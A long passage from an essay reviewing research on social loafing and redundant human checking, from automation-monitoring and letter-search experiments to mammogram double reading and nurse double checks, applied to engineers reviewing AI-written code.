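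The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used diffusion of responsibility in 1968 to explain why witnesses were less likely to help in an emergency if they thought others had noticed it too. Each witness may believe that help is needed but feel less personal duty to provide it. This differs from free riding because a free rider thinks the work will get done anyway, while someone who feels less responsible might not have considered whether it will.

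| Reason | What an engineer might think | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody will know how carefully I read. | Tracing each person's misses |
| Free riding | My colleague will catch it anyway. | Making each reading necessary |
| Sucker effect | Why should I do the work for both of us? | Evidence that the colleague is trying |
| Diffusion of responsibility | It's no more my job than anyone else's. | Giving one person a clear duty |

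Kerr's *Motivation losses in task-performing groups* (1983) demonstrated the sucker effect in an experiment where participants pumped air to reach a set target. As Shepperd recounts, they tried less hard with a capable, hard-working partner than they did alone, which is free riding. They also tried less hard when a capable partner slacked off, which is the sucker effect.

To check whether they were only copying a bad example, Kerr had other participants work for their own results beside a capable person who made little effort. These participants worked as hard as those who were alone. Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing* describes how one idle member can lead a group's hardest worker to do less, but Kerr's finding suggests that this happens when people share a result, not just because they see someone slacking.

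The table of panel gains doesn't account for the sucker effect. Suppose an engineer sees a colleague approve a 600-line change after one minute. The colleague has probably missed most of the bugs, so the engineer's own review matters more. But the engineer may resent doing the work for both of them and skim the change too. If the colleague missed just as many bugs through inexperience, the engineer might read more carefully instead.

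### Does it help if the task matters?

The collective effort model predicts that reviewers will reduce their effort less on outputs they care about. Shepperd describes a 1986 experiment in which students listed their thoughts about a proposed final exam. Among students working in pairs, those who might have to take the exam listed more thoughts than those told it was for another school or would be given after they graduated.

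A reward for the whole group can also make the result matter to its members. In a 1989 experiment by Shepperd and Wright, students listed uses for an object, and those working anonymously in a group produced fewer than those working alone. The difference disappeared when the group could skip a tedious memory task by doing well, even though nobody traced individual contributions.

Torka and colleagues expected the effect of teamwork to depend on how meaningful the task was, but found that it did not, contrary to the 1993 meta-analysis. Their finding doesn't refute the experiments, because comparing tasks across hundreds of studies is cruder than varying importance within one experiment. Still, a team would be unwise to assume that the importance of the payment code alone will keep reviewers from loafing.

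### When sharing makes people try harder

If the collective effort model is right, some shared checks should raise effort. For example, a strong member may work harder to make up for a weak one, which is called social compensation. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe experiments by Williams and Karau (1991) in which people generated ideas with an imaginary partner in another room. People who expected a strong partner produced less when the experimenters counted the ideas jointly than when they counted each person's separately. People who expected a weak partner produced more when the ideas were counted jointly if the goal mattered to them, and slightly less if it didn't.

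Researchers disagree about which tasks lead strong members to compensate for weak ones. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck say this occurs almost only in additive tasks, while *An empirical link between motivation gain and NBA statistics* associates it with disjunctive ones. For code review, the arithmetic supports the second view. A strong reviewer can make up for a colleague who catches only 30% of bugs if one objection is enough to reject the code, but if both must object, the panel can't catch more than 30%, however hard the strong reviewer works.

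The Köhler effect, in which weaker members try harder, occurs mainly in conjunctive tasks. According to Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, it is strongest when the members' abilities differ moderately and they know it. If they are nearly equal, it isn't clear who is holding the group back, and if the gap is very large, the weaker member has little hope of closing it. A less experienced reviewer might therefore try harder when both reviewers must object than when one objection is enough.

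People can also try harder when their abilities don't differ. In *Motivation Gains on Divisible Conjunctive Group Tasks*, Larson, Bihary and Egan found that participants persisted more on a challenging physical test when it was a critical part of a two-person task than when it was an individual task. By analogy, an engineer who alone checks a change's security, while a colleague checks its logic, might read more carefully than one who shares the whole check. But if that engineer misses a security hole, nobody else is checking for it.

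These gains also appear outside the laboratory. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues reanalysed 302,576 swims in individual and relay races and found evidence that teamwork can increase effort. This may not apply to reviewers, because the crowd sees every leg of a relay and a clock times it, while nobody can see how carefully an engineer reads.

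*Effort Gains in Occupational Teams* comes closer to ordinary work. In both of its studies, people reported larger effort gains when they felt indispensable to the team, while competition with colleagues had no significant effect. The paper concludes that indispensability matters more than competition. But a model that gave both the same weight fitted the data equally well, so the evidence that indispensability has an effect is stronger than the evidence that it matters more than competition.

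Torka and colleagues found that people reported trying harder when they had done so, but did not report trying less when they had eased off. So if reviewers say that sharing a check doesn't make them careless, that is weak evidence. Planted errors would be a better test.

Communication may also affect effort. *Effort And Performance* compares individuals with groups whose members shared the outcome. Members who couldn't communicate tried less hard than individuals. Groups that could interact outperformed both, and did as well as their best member would have done alone. That is a group's potential on a disjunctive task, so these groups had no measurable process loss. But their members could also exchange answers, so their better results don't prove they tried harder.

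Finally, the presence of others can change performance even when people don't share a result. *Group Performance* describes an experiment in which people put on their own shoes faster, but an unfamiliar lab coat more slowly, when someone else was in the room. A 1983 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies found the same pattern. The improvement is called social facilitation, and the decline is called social inhibition. The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed that the presence of others increases arousal, which makes people more likely to give their most habitual response. For someone reviewing mostly correct outputs, that response is approval. An onlooker might therefore make the reviewer faster but more likely to miss rare errors, though this is a guess based on other tasks.

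Researchers can explain almost any result afterwards because they have so many effects to choose from. They can attribute a reviewer's lower effort beside a strong colleague to free riding, lower effort beside an idle one to the sucker effect, and greater effort beside a weak one to social compensation. To test the theory, they have to commit to a prediction before they see the data.

Researchers could test whether free riding or diffusion of responsibility better explains the reduced effort by varying how reviewers' verdicts are combined. They could tell reviewers that their partner catches either 30% or 90% of errors, hide the partner's verdicts, and count the planted errors that each reviewer finds. If reviewers are free riding, they should find more errors with the weak partner when one objection is enough to reject an output, and more with the strong partner when both must object. If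 they find fewer errors than they do alone, and the drop is the same under both rules and with both partners, free riding would be a poor explanation and diffusion of responsibility a better one.

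## Do two people monitoring the same automated system catch more errors?

Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms in which two people watch the same automated system at the same time, an arrangement called a parallel check. Their job resembles a reviewer's in that the machine is nearly always right and a person has to notice the few times it isn't.

### Crews against single pilots

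Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second crew member protects against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. They found that crews and individuals were equally likely to make omission errors (overlooking a problem the machine failed to flag) and commission errors (following an instruction that their other instruments contradicted).

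Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 flew a simple flight simulation alone and 96 flew it in crews of a pilot and a co-pilot. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, report when they passed points on a map, and respond when gauges went into the red. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended what to do. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the map and gauges never were. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

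On average, participants made 1.85 of the six possible omission errors and 3.25 of the six possible commission errors, and adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either. If crew members monitored independently and only one had to notice a problem to prevent an error, squaring these error rates suggests that crews could have made about 0.6 omission errors and 1.8 commission errors. With 48 crews and 48 single pilots, the experiment would almost certainly have detected improvements that large, though it could easily have missed an improvement of half an error.

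The crews therefore fell well short of that figure, for at least three possible reasons. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem had to speak up and be believed, which could cause coordination loss. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, as a stand-in for navigation and radio work. This took attention away from monitoring, so the crew's true potential was lower than the calculation suggests. Finally, both students may have tried less hard, which would be motivation loss. Nobody recorded how often each student looked at the gauges, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

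Skitka mentions a parallel simulation in which crews of professional pilots also showed automation bias. The simulation did not include pilots working alone, so it doesn't show whether one pilot would make more of these errors than a crew.

### Counting the checks

Researchers in Berlin measured effort more directly, using a simulated chemical plant that records each time an operator checks the automation. In a 2007 experiment by Domeinski and colleagues, some participants believed they were monitoring alone and others believed a crewmate was monitoring too. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports that the second group checked the automation less often and were more likely to miss its failures.

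In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found the same with 46 participants. People who believed they had a crewmate made fewer checks than people working alone and more often missed unexpected failures. The effect was smaller in a third group, who also had a crewmate but expected the experimenters to track each person's monitoring and report it back.

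Each person did less when working in a pair, but neither experiment compared the pair's combined checks with a single operator's. The single operators also checked so much that a partner would have had little left to add.

### The 2016 experiment

Cymek and colleagues designed an experiment to make that comparison. Their 36 participants, all but one of them students, did three tasks at once for about 48 minutes. They calculated how much of each chemical to order, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed and controlled a series of reaction chambers.

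For each of the 144 chambers, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. The operator could accept this or check it by clicking on the raw data. A full check required opening two readings. If the operator did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another soon followed, but each click added three seconds.

Some participants did all three tasks alone. The others met a partner who would share only the monitoring, and sat at neighbouring workstations separated by a wall, where they were told not to talk. The experimenters said they would evaluate only the team's performance. If either partner detected an error, it would count for both (the "reject if anyone objects" rule), though the other would not be alerted. The teamwork was staged, and the experimenters worked out afterwards which chambers at least one partner had checked.

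| | Chambers fully checked, of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both members together | 125.00 | 87% |

Each member of a pair made about 25% fewer checks than a person working alone, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Together, the pair covered 12.7 more chambers than one person, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

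Steiner's formula requires an estimate of how many chambers the pairs could have checked. A person working alone left 22% of chambers unchecked. If two such people skipped chambers independently, both would skip about 4.9% of them (0.22 × 0.22), so together they would check about 137 of the 144. The pairs checked 125, so their process loss was about 12 chambers.

The same calculation with the lower rate shows how much of this comes from reduced effort. A member of a pair left 41% unchecked, and two such people would cover about 119 chambers. Reduced effort should therefore have cost the pairs about 17.5 chambers, which is more than they actually lost:

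137.0 − 17.5 + 5.5 = 125.0

The extra 5.5 chambers mean that partners overlapped less than expected by chance. They couldn't see each other's screens, so they can't have divided the work deliberately. One possible explanation is that partners put in unequal effort. If one member of each pair had kept checking 78% of chambers while the other dropped to 39%, their average would still be 59%, but together they would cover almost exactly 125 chambers.

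The calculation assumes that the people working alone were comparable with those in pairs and would have skipped chambers independently. If they tended to skip the same ones, the potential was below 137. For example, with a correlation of 0.2 between their omissions, the potential would be 132 and the process loss only seven chambers.

Sampling error is a bigger problem. The 95% confidence interval for the pairs' advantage over one person, calculated from the reported test, runs from about 6 fewer chambers to 31 more. That range includes both no gain and the 25 extra chambers that two people could have covered without process loss. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the test appears to count each pair's score twice, once for each member.

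Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. Their data are compatible with full cancellation but don't establish it. The best estimate is that pairs achieved about half of the possible gain.

The trend over the session suggests that the benefit might shrink with time. People working alone checked slightly more as they gained practice, while members of pairs checked slightly less. The pairs were clearly ahead in the first two of the twelve blocks but had almost no lead in nearly all of the others.

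The automation never made a mistake during the experiment because the researchers wanted participants to trust it as operators trust real systems that rarely fail. The experiment therefore measured participants' checks but not whether they would catch an error. An operator can open both readings and still overlook a contradiction between them, just as an engineer can scroll through a whole file without noticing the bug.

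### When the automation did fail

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) counted both checks and failures found. In two experiments, participants did several tasks at once, monitoring the automation either alone or with a partner. Pair members who expected only a team score made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's.

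Other pair members expected individual feedback after the experiment. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as a pair they did better than one person. Feedback given after the experiment can't improve people's ability or coordination during it, so this is the best evidence that the other pairs' poor results came from lower motivation.

It is less clear why a 25% drop eliminated the whole advantage. The table shows how far each member's hit rate can fall before a pair does no better than one person, assuming that the two miss failures independently and that a pair catches a failure if either member detects it.

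| Hit rate of one person alone | Hit rate per member at which a pair only equals that | Drop that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 46% |
| 60% | 37% | 39% |
| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

A 25% drop in each person's detection rate cancels the gain from adding a second person only if one person alone already finds about 89% of failures. So either the people working alone found that many, or the partners tended to miss the same failures, or the pairs kept a small advantage that the experiments could not detect.

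The table also suggests that loafing reduces a panel's advantage least where errors are hard to find. At a hit rate of 30%, about that of the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages, each of two reviewers would have to lose nearly half of their hit rate before the pair caught no more errors than one reviewer working alone. If they also had the same blind spots, a smaller drop would cancel the advantage.

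### From control rooms to code review

The participants in the 2016 Berlin experiment were mostly students with no experience of the task, who received 15 euros or course credit. A missed failure harmed nobody, and they didn't have to see their partner the next day. Engineers have more reason to be careful, but their experience may not stop them from monitoring automation too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on this problem in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found it in experts as well as novices.

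Because the teamwork was staged and the partners could not talk, the drop in each person's checking can't have come from confusion between them. Two engineers who approve a change separately, without reading each other's comments, work in much the same way. Engineers who discuss the change might encourage each other or pass on mistakes, and the Berlin experiments can't show which.

Competing tasks make the 2016 experiment harder to interpret. Members of pairs shared the monitoring, but each remained solely responsible for their own chemical and coolant tasks. Someone who skipped a check may have used the time to do those tasks better. Cymek and colleagues did not report results for the other tasks, so it isn't clear whether people tried less hard overall or moved their effort to work that nobody else would do.

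The result for monitoring is the same either way, and most engineers also have their own work waiting while they review. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people monitor automation too little when manual tasks compete for their attention. Reviewers with nothing else to do might therefore reduce their monitoring less than these students did.

The check was also much simpler than a code review. Two clicks were enough to settle whether the machine was right, so one diligent person could in principle have done all the checking alone. In a code review, a second engineer may understand something that the first does not, however carefully the first one reads. The collective effort model predicts less loafing in that case, provided the second engineer knows they may have something to add.

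The 2016 experiment also fits Torka and colleagues' finding that people don't report reducing their effort. Pair members knew they shared responsibility for the monitoring, but they reported feeling no less motivated and no less accountable for the result than people working alone.

### Can adding people make things worse?

In these experiments, the worst plausible outcome was that a second person added nothing. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra people can even make a system less safe. He wrote after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when experts were urging the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities.

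He described three ways adding guards could backfire. The first is common-cause failure, because each new guard might be working for the attackers. The second is overcompensation, in which managers take more risks because they feel well protected. A software team might likewise let an AI agent make bolder changes because two people will review them. The third is social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others.

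*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, puts numbers on the shirking argument. A single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With two guards, each is 60% effective, so if they fail independently, at least one succeeds 84% of the time. With five, each is only 15% effective and at least one succeeds 56% of the time, and with six, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero.

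Bunn changed one assumption by multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, instead of subtracting 15 points. He then tried a milder factor of 0.95. The table gives the group's effectiveness under each version.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
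| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse disappears if each new guard removes a proportion of the remaining effort instead of a fixed amount. Bunn found this more plausible, since many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think each one is useless. But neither he nor Sagan had data on the true shape of the curve.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument and found that shirking alone wasted guards but did not reduce security, though it worsened the damage from infiltrators. This adds little evidence about shirking, because the simulation kept each guard's effectiveness at or above 55%, so a large enough force could always make up for the loss.

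Anecdotes don't settle the matter either. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had helped review it. Norman suspects the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. That may be true, but nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found it.

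The Berlin experiments support the first step of Sagan's argument but not his conclusion. In 2016, adding a partner lowered the share of chambers each person checked from 78% to 59%, a bigger drop than the 15 points in his example. The pairs still covered more chambers than one person, though chance could explain the difference.

The effect of adding a third person would depend on how much less each person then checked. If each person's checking fell by another 19 points, three people would together cover 78% of chambers, the same as one person alone. If it stayed at 59%, they would cover 93%. In the rope-pulling experiment with sham partners, effort hardly changed after the second imagined partner, which favours the 93% figure, but pulling a rope is a very different task from monitoring. None of the monitoring experiments tested more than two people.

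## Does it matter whether the second reviewer sees the first verdict?

In the Berlin monitoring experiments, two people watched the same system at the same time. When two engineers review a change, they more often work one after the other (a sequential check), and the second can usually see the first one's verdict. A check is blinded if the second engineer can't see that verdict.

According to the collective effort model, the first reviewer should try harder when the second will see the verdict, because the second may notice an error the first missed. The second reviewer should try less hard, because they can see how good the first is, and another reading looks pointless if the first seems to catch everything.

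### A double check in a chemical plant

Cymek and Manzey tested this in *Sequential human redundancy* (2022). Cymek's *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) summarises their two experiments, in which participants did three tasks at once in simulated chemical production. One task was quality control, which some did alone and others as the first or second of two checkers.

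In the blinded experiment, neither partner checked less than people working alone. In the other experiment, second checkers who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked much less and were worse at detecting deficient products. First checkers, who knew that their partner would receive their verdicts, worked as hard as people working alone.

The 2016 monitoring experiment couldn't rule out that people who skipped a shared check were spending the time on other work. Here, the second checkers put no extra effort into their own parallel task, so they were doing less overall. Even so, pairs found more deficient products than people working alone in both experiments.

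Blinding can't fully explain why partners in the first experiment kept up their effort, because partners in the 2016 monitoring experiment couldn't see each other's verdicts either and still eased off.

### Searching for letters in pairs

Cymek then removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 images that imitated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among Fs. Only 32 images contained an E, and there were 36 Es in all. The images were blurred, and moving the mouse over one sharpened only a small rectangle, so the software could record how much of each image participants inspected and for how long. There was no time limit, but the frame around each set of four images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36.

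In the blinded experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first of two inspectors and 21 believed they were the second. According to the instructions, only the pair's joint result would count. Second inspectors had to wait about eight minutes for the first images to "arrive", although the computers were not connected. Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by merging two people's data, and counted an E as found if either person had marked it.

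People working alone found 3.58 of the 9 Es in each block of 80 images. First inspectors found 4.47, second inspectors found 4.10, and pairs found 6.38. The three groups of individuals did not differ significantly in search time or in the area they inspected, so there was no sign of loafing.

To compare the pairs with their potential, we can start from the 5.42 Es that a person working alone missed. If two such people missed letters independently, they would find

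1 − (5.42/9)² ≈ 63.7%

of the Es. The paper gives 64.9%, which doesn't follow from its own figures. The pairs found 70.9%, which looks like a process gain. But two independent inspectors with the hit rates of the actual first and second inspectors would have found 72.6%, slightly more than the pairs did. So the pairs beat the solo benchmark only because their members found more letters than people working alone, and chance could explain that difference (p = 0.14).

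The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate loafing. With about 20 people in each group, it had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a drop in effort of 0.44 standard deviations, the average in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis. Still, members of pairs did slightly better than people working alone, so there is no sign of such a drop.

Pairs raised more false alarms than one person did, 3.00 against 1.60 over the whole session (p = 0.035). They also found about 11 more Es in the same images, or about eight for each extra false alarm.

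### When the marks are visible

In Cymek's other experiment, 57 people did the same task, 19 in each group, but second inspectors saw red squares that their partner had supposedly placed. The squares were actually scripted. In the first three blocks, they marked every E and nothing else. The last block had no squares, as if a reliable partner had suddenly grown tired, which left nine Es for the second inspector to find.

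| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search time per image | 7.62 s | 8.89 s | 7.02 s | 16.04 s |
| Area inspected | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Es found in the last block, of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors, as the collective effort model predicts. But second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone in time, area or Es found, so their shorter searches aren't evidence of social loafing. Part of the gap arose because first inspectors searched for longer than people working alone, though that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

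Second inspectors were 0.6 seconds faster per image than people working alone, but the marks could account for this difference. In the first three blocks, 24 images already had all their Es marked. Someone who skipped those images and searched all the others normally would have saved just under 0.6 seconds per image on average. The times are therefore no evidence that second inspectors searched unmarked images less carefully than they would have alone.

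Second inspectors agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had put in as much effort as they would have alone (averages of 5.18 and 6.12 out of 7, p = 0.051). Cymek takes this as a sign that second inspectors deliberately chose a quicker check. Pair members in the 2016 monitoring experiment reported no loss of motivation, so people may notice that they are making less effort only when they can see what their partner has done.

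Pairs found 67.3% of the Es in the last block. Cymek compares this with 62.8% for two independent people, but calculates that figure from the solo average over all four blocks, 3.51 Es. People working alone found only 3.21 in the last block, which gives a benchmark of 58.6%. The pairs' advantage is therefore larger than Cymek's comparison shows.

However, these pairs are partly artificial. The second inspectors had seen a flawless partner for three blocks, but Cymek combined their finds with those of real first inspectors, who found fewer than half of the Es. If the second inspectors had seen those people's marks, they would have noticed early on that many Es remained, and might have searched harder.

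The clearest effect of the visible marks was that second inspectors raised significantly fewer false alarms than first inspectors or people working alone. They may have learned what a real E looks like from the 27 correct marks. Or they may have hesitated to mark something that a reliable partner had passed over, and the same caution could keep a code reviewer from reporting a real bug. Second inspectors found about as many of the nine unmarked Es as people working alone, which is evidence against hesitation, though nine letters is a small sample.

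Pairs still raised more false alarms than one person because every mark by either partner counted. The scripted partner never raised a false alarm, so the experiment doesn't show whether second inspectors would have removed a colleague's false alarms.

### Why the results differ

Seeing the first verdict made second checkers put in much less effort in the chemical plant, but only slightly less, if at all, in the letter search. Cymek suggests that competing tasks explain the difference, because busy people have more reason to leave a check to someone else. If so, engineers who review between their own tasks are more like the checkers in the chemical plant than the inspectors who only had to find letters.

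The marks also differed. An alert in the chemical plant did not show which reading was wrong, so confirming it meant checking all of them. In the letter search, the square showed exactly where to look. Cymek had expected this to increase loafing, because second inspectors could confirm the marks and rush through everything else. The marks therefore can't easily explain why loafing was weaker in the letter search.

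A third possibility is that second inspectors did loaf and the experiment missed it. With 19 people per group, a difference had to be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The loafing in the chemical plant was very large, so the letter search probably produced less of it, but the experiment could have missed a moderate amount.

### What the second reviewer thinks of the first

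Two earlier studies varied how good the first checker was or seemed to be. In one, *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), students looked for errors in documents. Cymek reports that those who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable one did not. This task is closer to reviewing an AI's text or code than searching for letters is.

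Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied people who examine materials for hidden flaws. In one experiment, 29 trainees and researchers evaluated ultrasonic images of a copper component twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing that a partner would repeat the task after them. They did equally well both times. But they missed an average of only one flaw in 37, so loafing would have been hard to detect from missed flaws.

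In Bertović's other experiment, 55 people checked a report that a partner had supposedly written. It contained 13 errors: three missing flaws, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Some participants were told that the partner had years of experience. Bertović expected this to make them less careful, but they performed better, though Cymek says the two groups did not differ in the flaws they detected.

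Cymek's explanation is that the partner had found only 66% of the flaws, so everyone could see that the report needed checking. But Bertović's own figures put the share at about 92%. The explanation may still hold, because more than a fifth of the flaw sizes were wrong. The experiment tests the effect of a colleague's reputation. It can't show what hiding the verdict would do, because everyone saw the partner's results.

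When engineers review AI-written code, the first reviewer's record may matter more than whether the second reviewer sees the verdict. A second engineer who keeps finding bugs in code that a colleague approved has good reason to keep checking that colleague's approvals. But if the AI rarely makes mistakes, even a careless first reviewer will look reliable.

### Double reading of mammograms

Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 examinations. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second radiologist, who couldn't see the first verdict, recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading found 13% more cancers but added 530 false alarms, between six and seven for each additional cancer.

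Double reading appears to have caused fewer false alarms per extra cancer in a programme that settled disagreements by consensus or arbitration. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covers 28,636 women. Double reading found 148 cancers and single reading 137, with 33 more false alarms, or three for each extra cancer. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 94.8% with double reading and 87.8% with single reading. That difference was significant, but the difference in cancers found per thousand women was not. The programmes differed in other ways too, so arbitration may not explain the lower number of false alarms per extra cancer.

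Neither study measures social loafing. In the study of 99,013 examinations, "single reading" means the verdict of the first radiologist, who knew that a colleague would read the same images. If first readers made less effort because of this, they would have left more cancers for the second reader to find, making double reading look better than it is.

The study closest to our question is Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), which compared blinded with non-blinded double reading in a Dutch cancer screening programme. According to Cymek, blinded reading detected marginally more cancers but raised slightly more false alarms. So second readers who can see the first verdict seem to object a little less often, which avoids some false alarms but misses some cancers. The study did not measure effort, so we cannot tell whether these readers looked less carefully or just deferred to a colleague.

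### Double-checking of medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose before a patient receives it. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors. Of the three good studies, one found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether the second nurse checked independently or after hearing the first nurse's information (a "primed" check).

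In *Associations between double checking and medication administration*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital's rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. About 1% of those received an independent check and 92.5% a primed one, according to Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*. The rest received an incomplete check or none.

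Westbrook, Li and colleagues found that primed checks took over six minutes on average and did not reduce errors or their severity compared with single checks. This is the strongest field evidence against visible verdicts, but the nurses weren't randomly assigned to one kind of check, and only about 36 doses (1%) were checked independently, far too few to show whether independent checks would have done better. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* notes that a documented check need not be an independent one, so a log of approvals would not have revealed the problem.

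*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised simulation in which 82 nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in pairs whose members checked separately. A single check found 66.3% of the errors, and an independent double check found 77.7%. Two nurses who each caught 66.3% and missed errors independently would together have found 88.6%, so the pairs achieved about half of the possible gain.

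Lower effort explains part of the shortfall. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, which argues against mandatory double checks, Westbrook (2026) reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect the errors when working in pairs. If this applied equally to both nurses, their joint potential would fall from 88.6% to about 84%. The remaining six points could come from errors that both nurses found hard. The 10% figure describes individual nurses, so it doesn't contradict the finding that pairs caught more errors.

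The average also hides a large difference between experienced and less experienced nurses. Experienced nurses found 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with a double check, close to the 86.5% expected if the two nurses missed errors independently. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a double check. They loafed most as first checkers, even though their colleague was checking separately, so independent checks don't always prevent loafing.

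The benefit may also depend on the type of error. ECRI's *Independent double checks* describes a 2018 simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which single checks caught 54% of wrong vials and double checks caught all of them. For errors in calculating a dose from the patient's weight, detection rose from 9% to 33%. Two nurses working independently at the single-check rates would have caught only 79% of the wrong vials and 17% of the dose errors. A second nurse might notice more when the task is explicitly to check, but a single simulation could also exaggerate the benefit.

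Westbrook cites a 2024 study by Konwinski and colleagues of a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. This fits the evidence that routine primed checks add little, but it doesn't show what the unit would have gained from independent ones.

The evidence for two-person checks looks worse outside healthcare. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and two people didn't detect more errors than one in any of them. The review appeared before Cymek's letter-search experiments, in which pairs clearly did better. It also combines different kinds of double check, so it isn't evidence against blinded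 ones specifically.

### What a visible verdict costs and saves

If one objection is enough to reject an output, a second reading can help only when the first reviewer approved the output, and seeing that approval discourages the second reviewer from reading carefully. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 outputs are faulty. A first reviewer who catches 60% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones approves 89.5 outputs on average, including four faulty ones. The panel's result depends on how many of those four the second reviewer catches.

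| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Faulty outputs the panel catches, of 10 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8.4 |
| 40% | 7.6 |
| 20% | 6.8 |
| 0% | 6.0 |

A second reviewer who sees the first verdict can skip the 10.5 outputs that the first reviewer flagged, since the team will reject them anyway. At five minutes each, that saves about 53 minutes. But if seeing the approvals means the second reviewer catches only 40% of the first reviewer's misses instead of 60%, the panel lets through 0.8 more faulty outputs. Showing the verdict is then worthwhile only if a faulty output does less harm than losing about 66 minutes of a reviewer's time. The second reviewer could save more time by reading the approved outputs faster, but would then miss more faulty ones.

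The letter search suggests that showing the first inspector's marks to the second may not save the team time. Pairs spent 16.04 seconds per image with visible marks and 15.31 seconds without them, because first inspectors took longer when they knew a partner would see their work. These figures come from separate groups, so the small difference could be chance.

Showing the second reviewer the first verdict also doesn't by itself reduce a panel's false alarms. The second reviewer might raise fewer, but the first reviewer's remain unless the second is allowed to overrule them. If the second reviewer rereads only the 10.5 flagged outputs and the panel rejects only those that both object to, false alarms nearly disappear. This takes about a tenth of the reading of a full second check. But if the two verdicts are independent, the panel catches only 3.6 of the ten faulty outputs.

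In practice, it would probably catch more than 3.6, because a reviewer who can read a colleague's objection only has to recognise the bug, not find it again. Reading the reasons for an objection can therefore improve the second verdict, but an approval gives the second reviewer nothing to examine.

Blinded panels can also reduce false alarms. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes experiments in which people searched separately for weapons in baggage scans or tumours in mammograms. Combining two people's results raised the number of rare targets found, and in the baggage task it also lowered the number of harmless items flagged. According to the formulas, combining yes-or-no verdicts can't achieve both improvements at once, but averaging can if people also indicate how sure they are, because one person's confident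 rejection can outweigh another's vague suspicion.

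## Do people check less carefully when the first checker is a machine?

A software team can have an AI review each change before an engineer reads it. The engineer then checks the change knowing the AI's verdict. A second checker may put in less effort when the first is a person with an excellent record. A machine with an excellent record might have the same effect, though possibly for a different reason, because people may see it as a tool rather than a colleague.

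### Can a machine be a member of the group?

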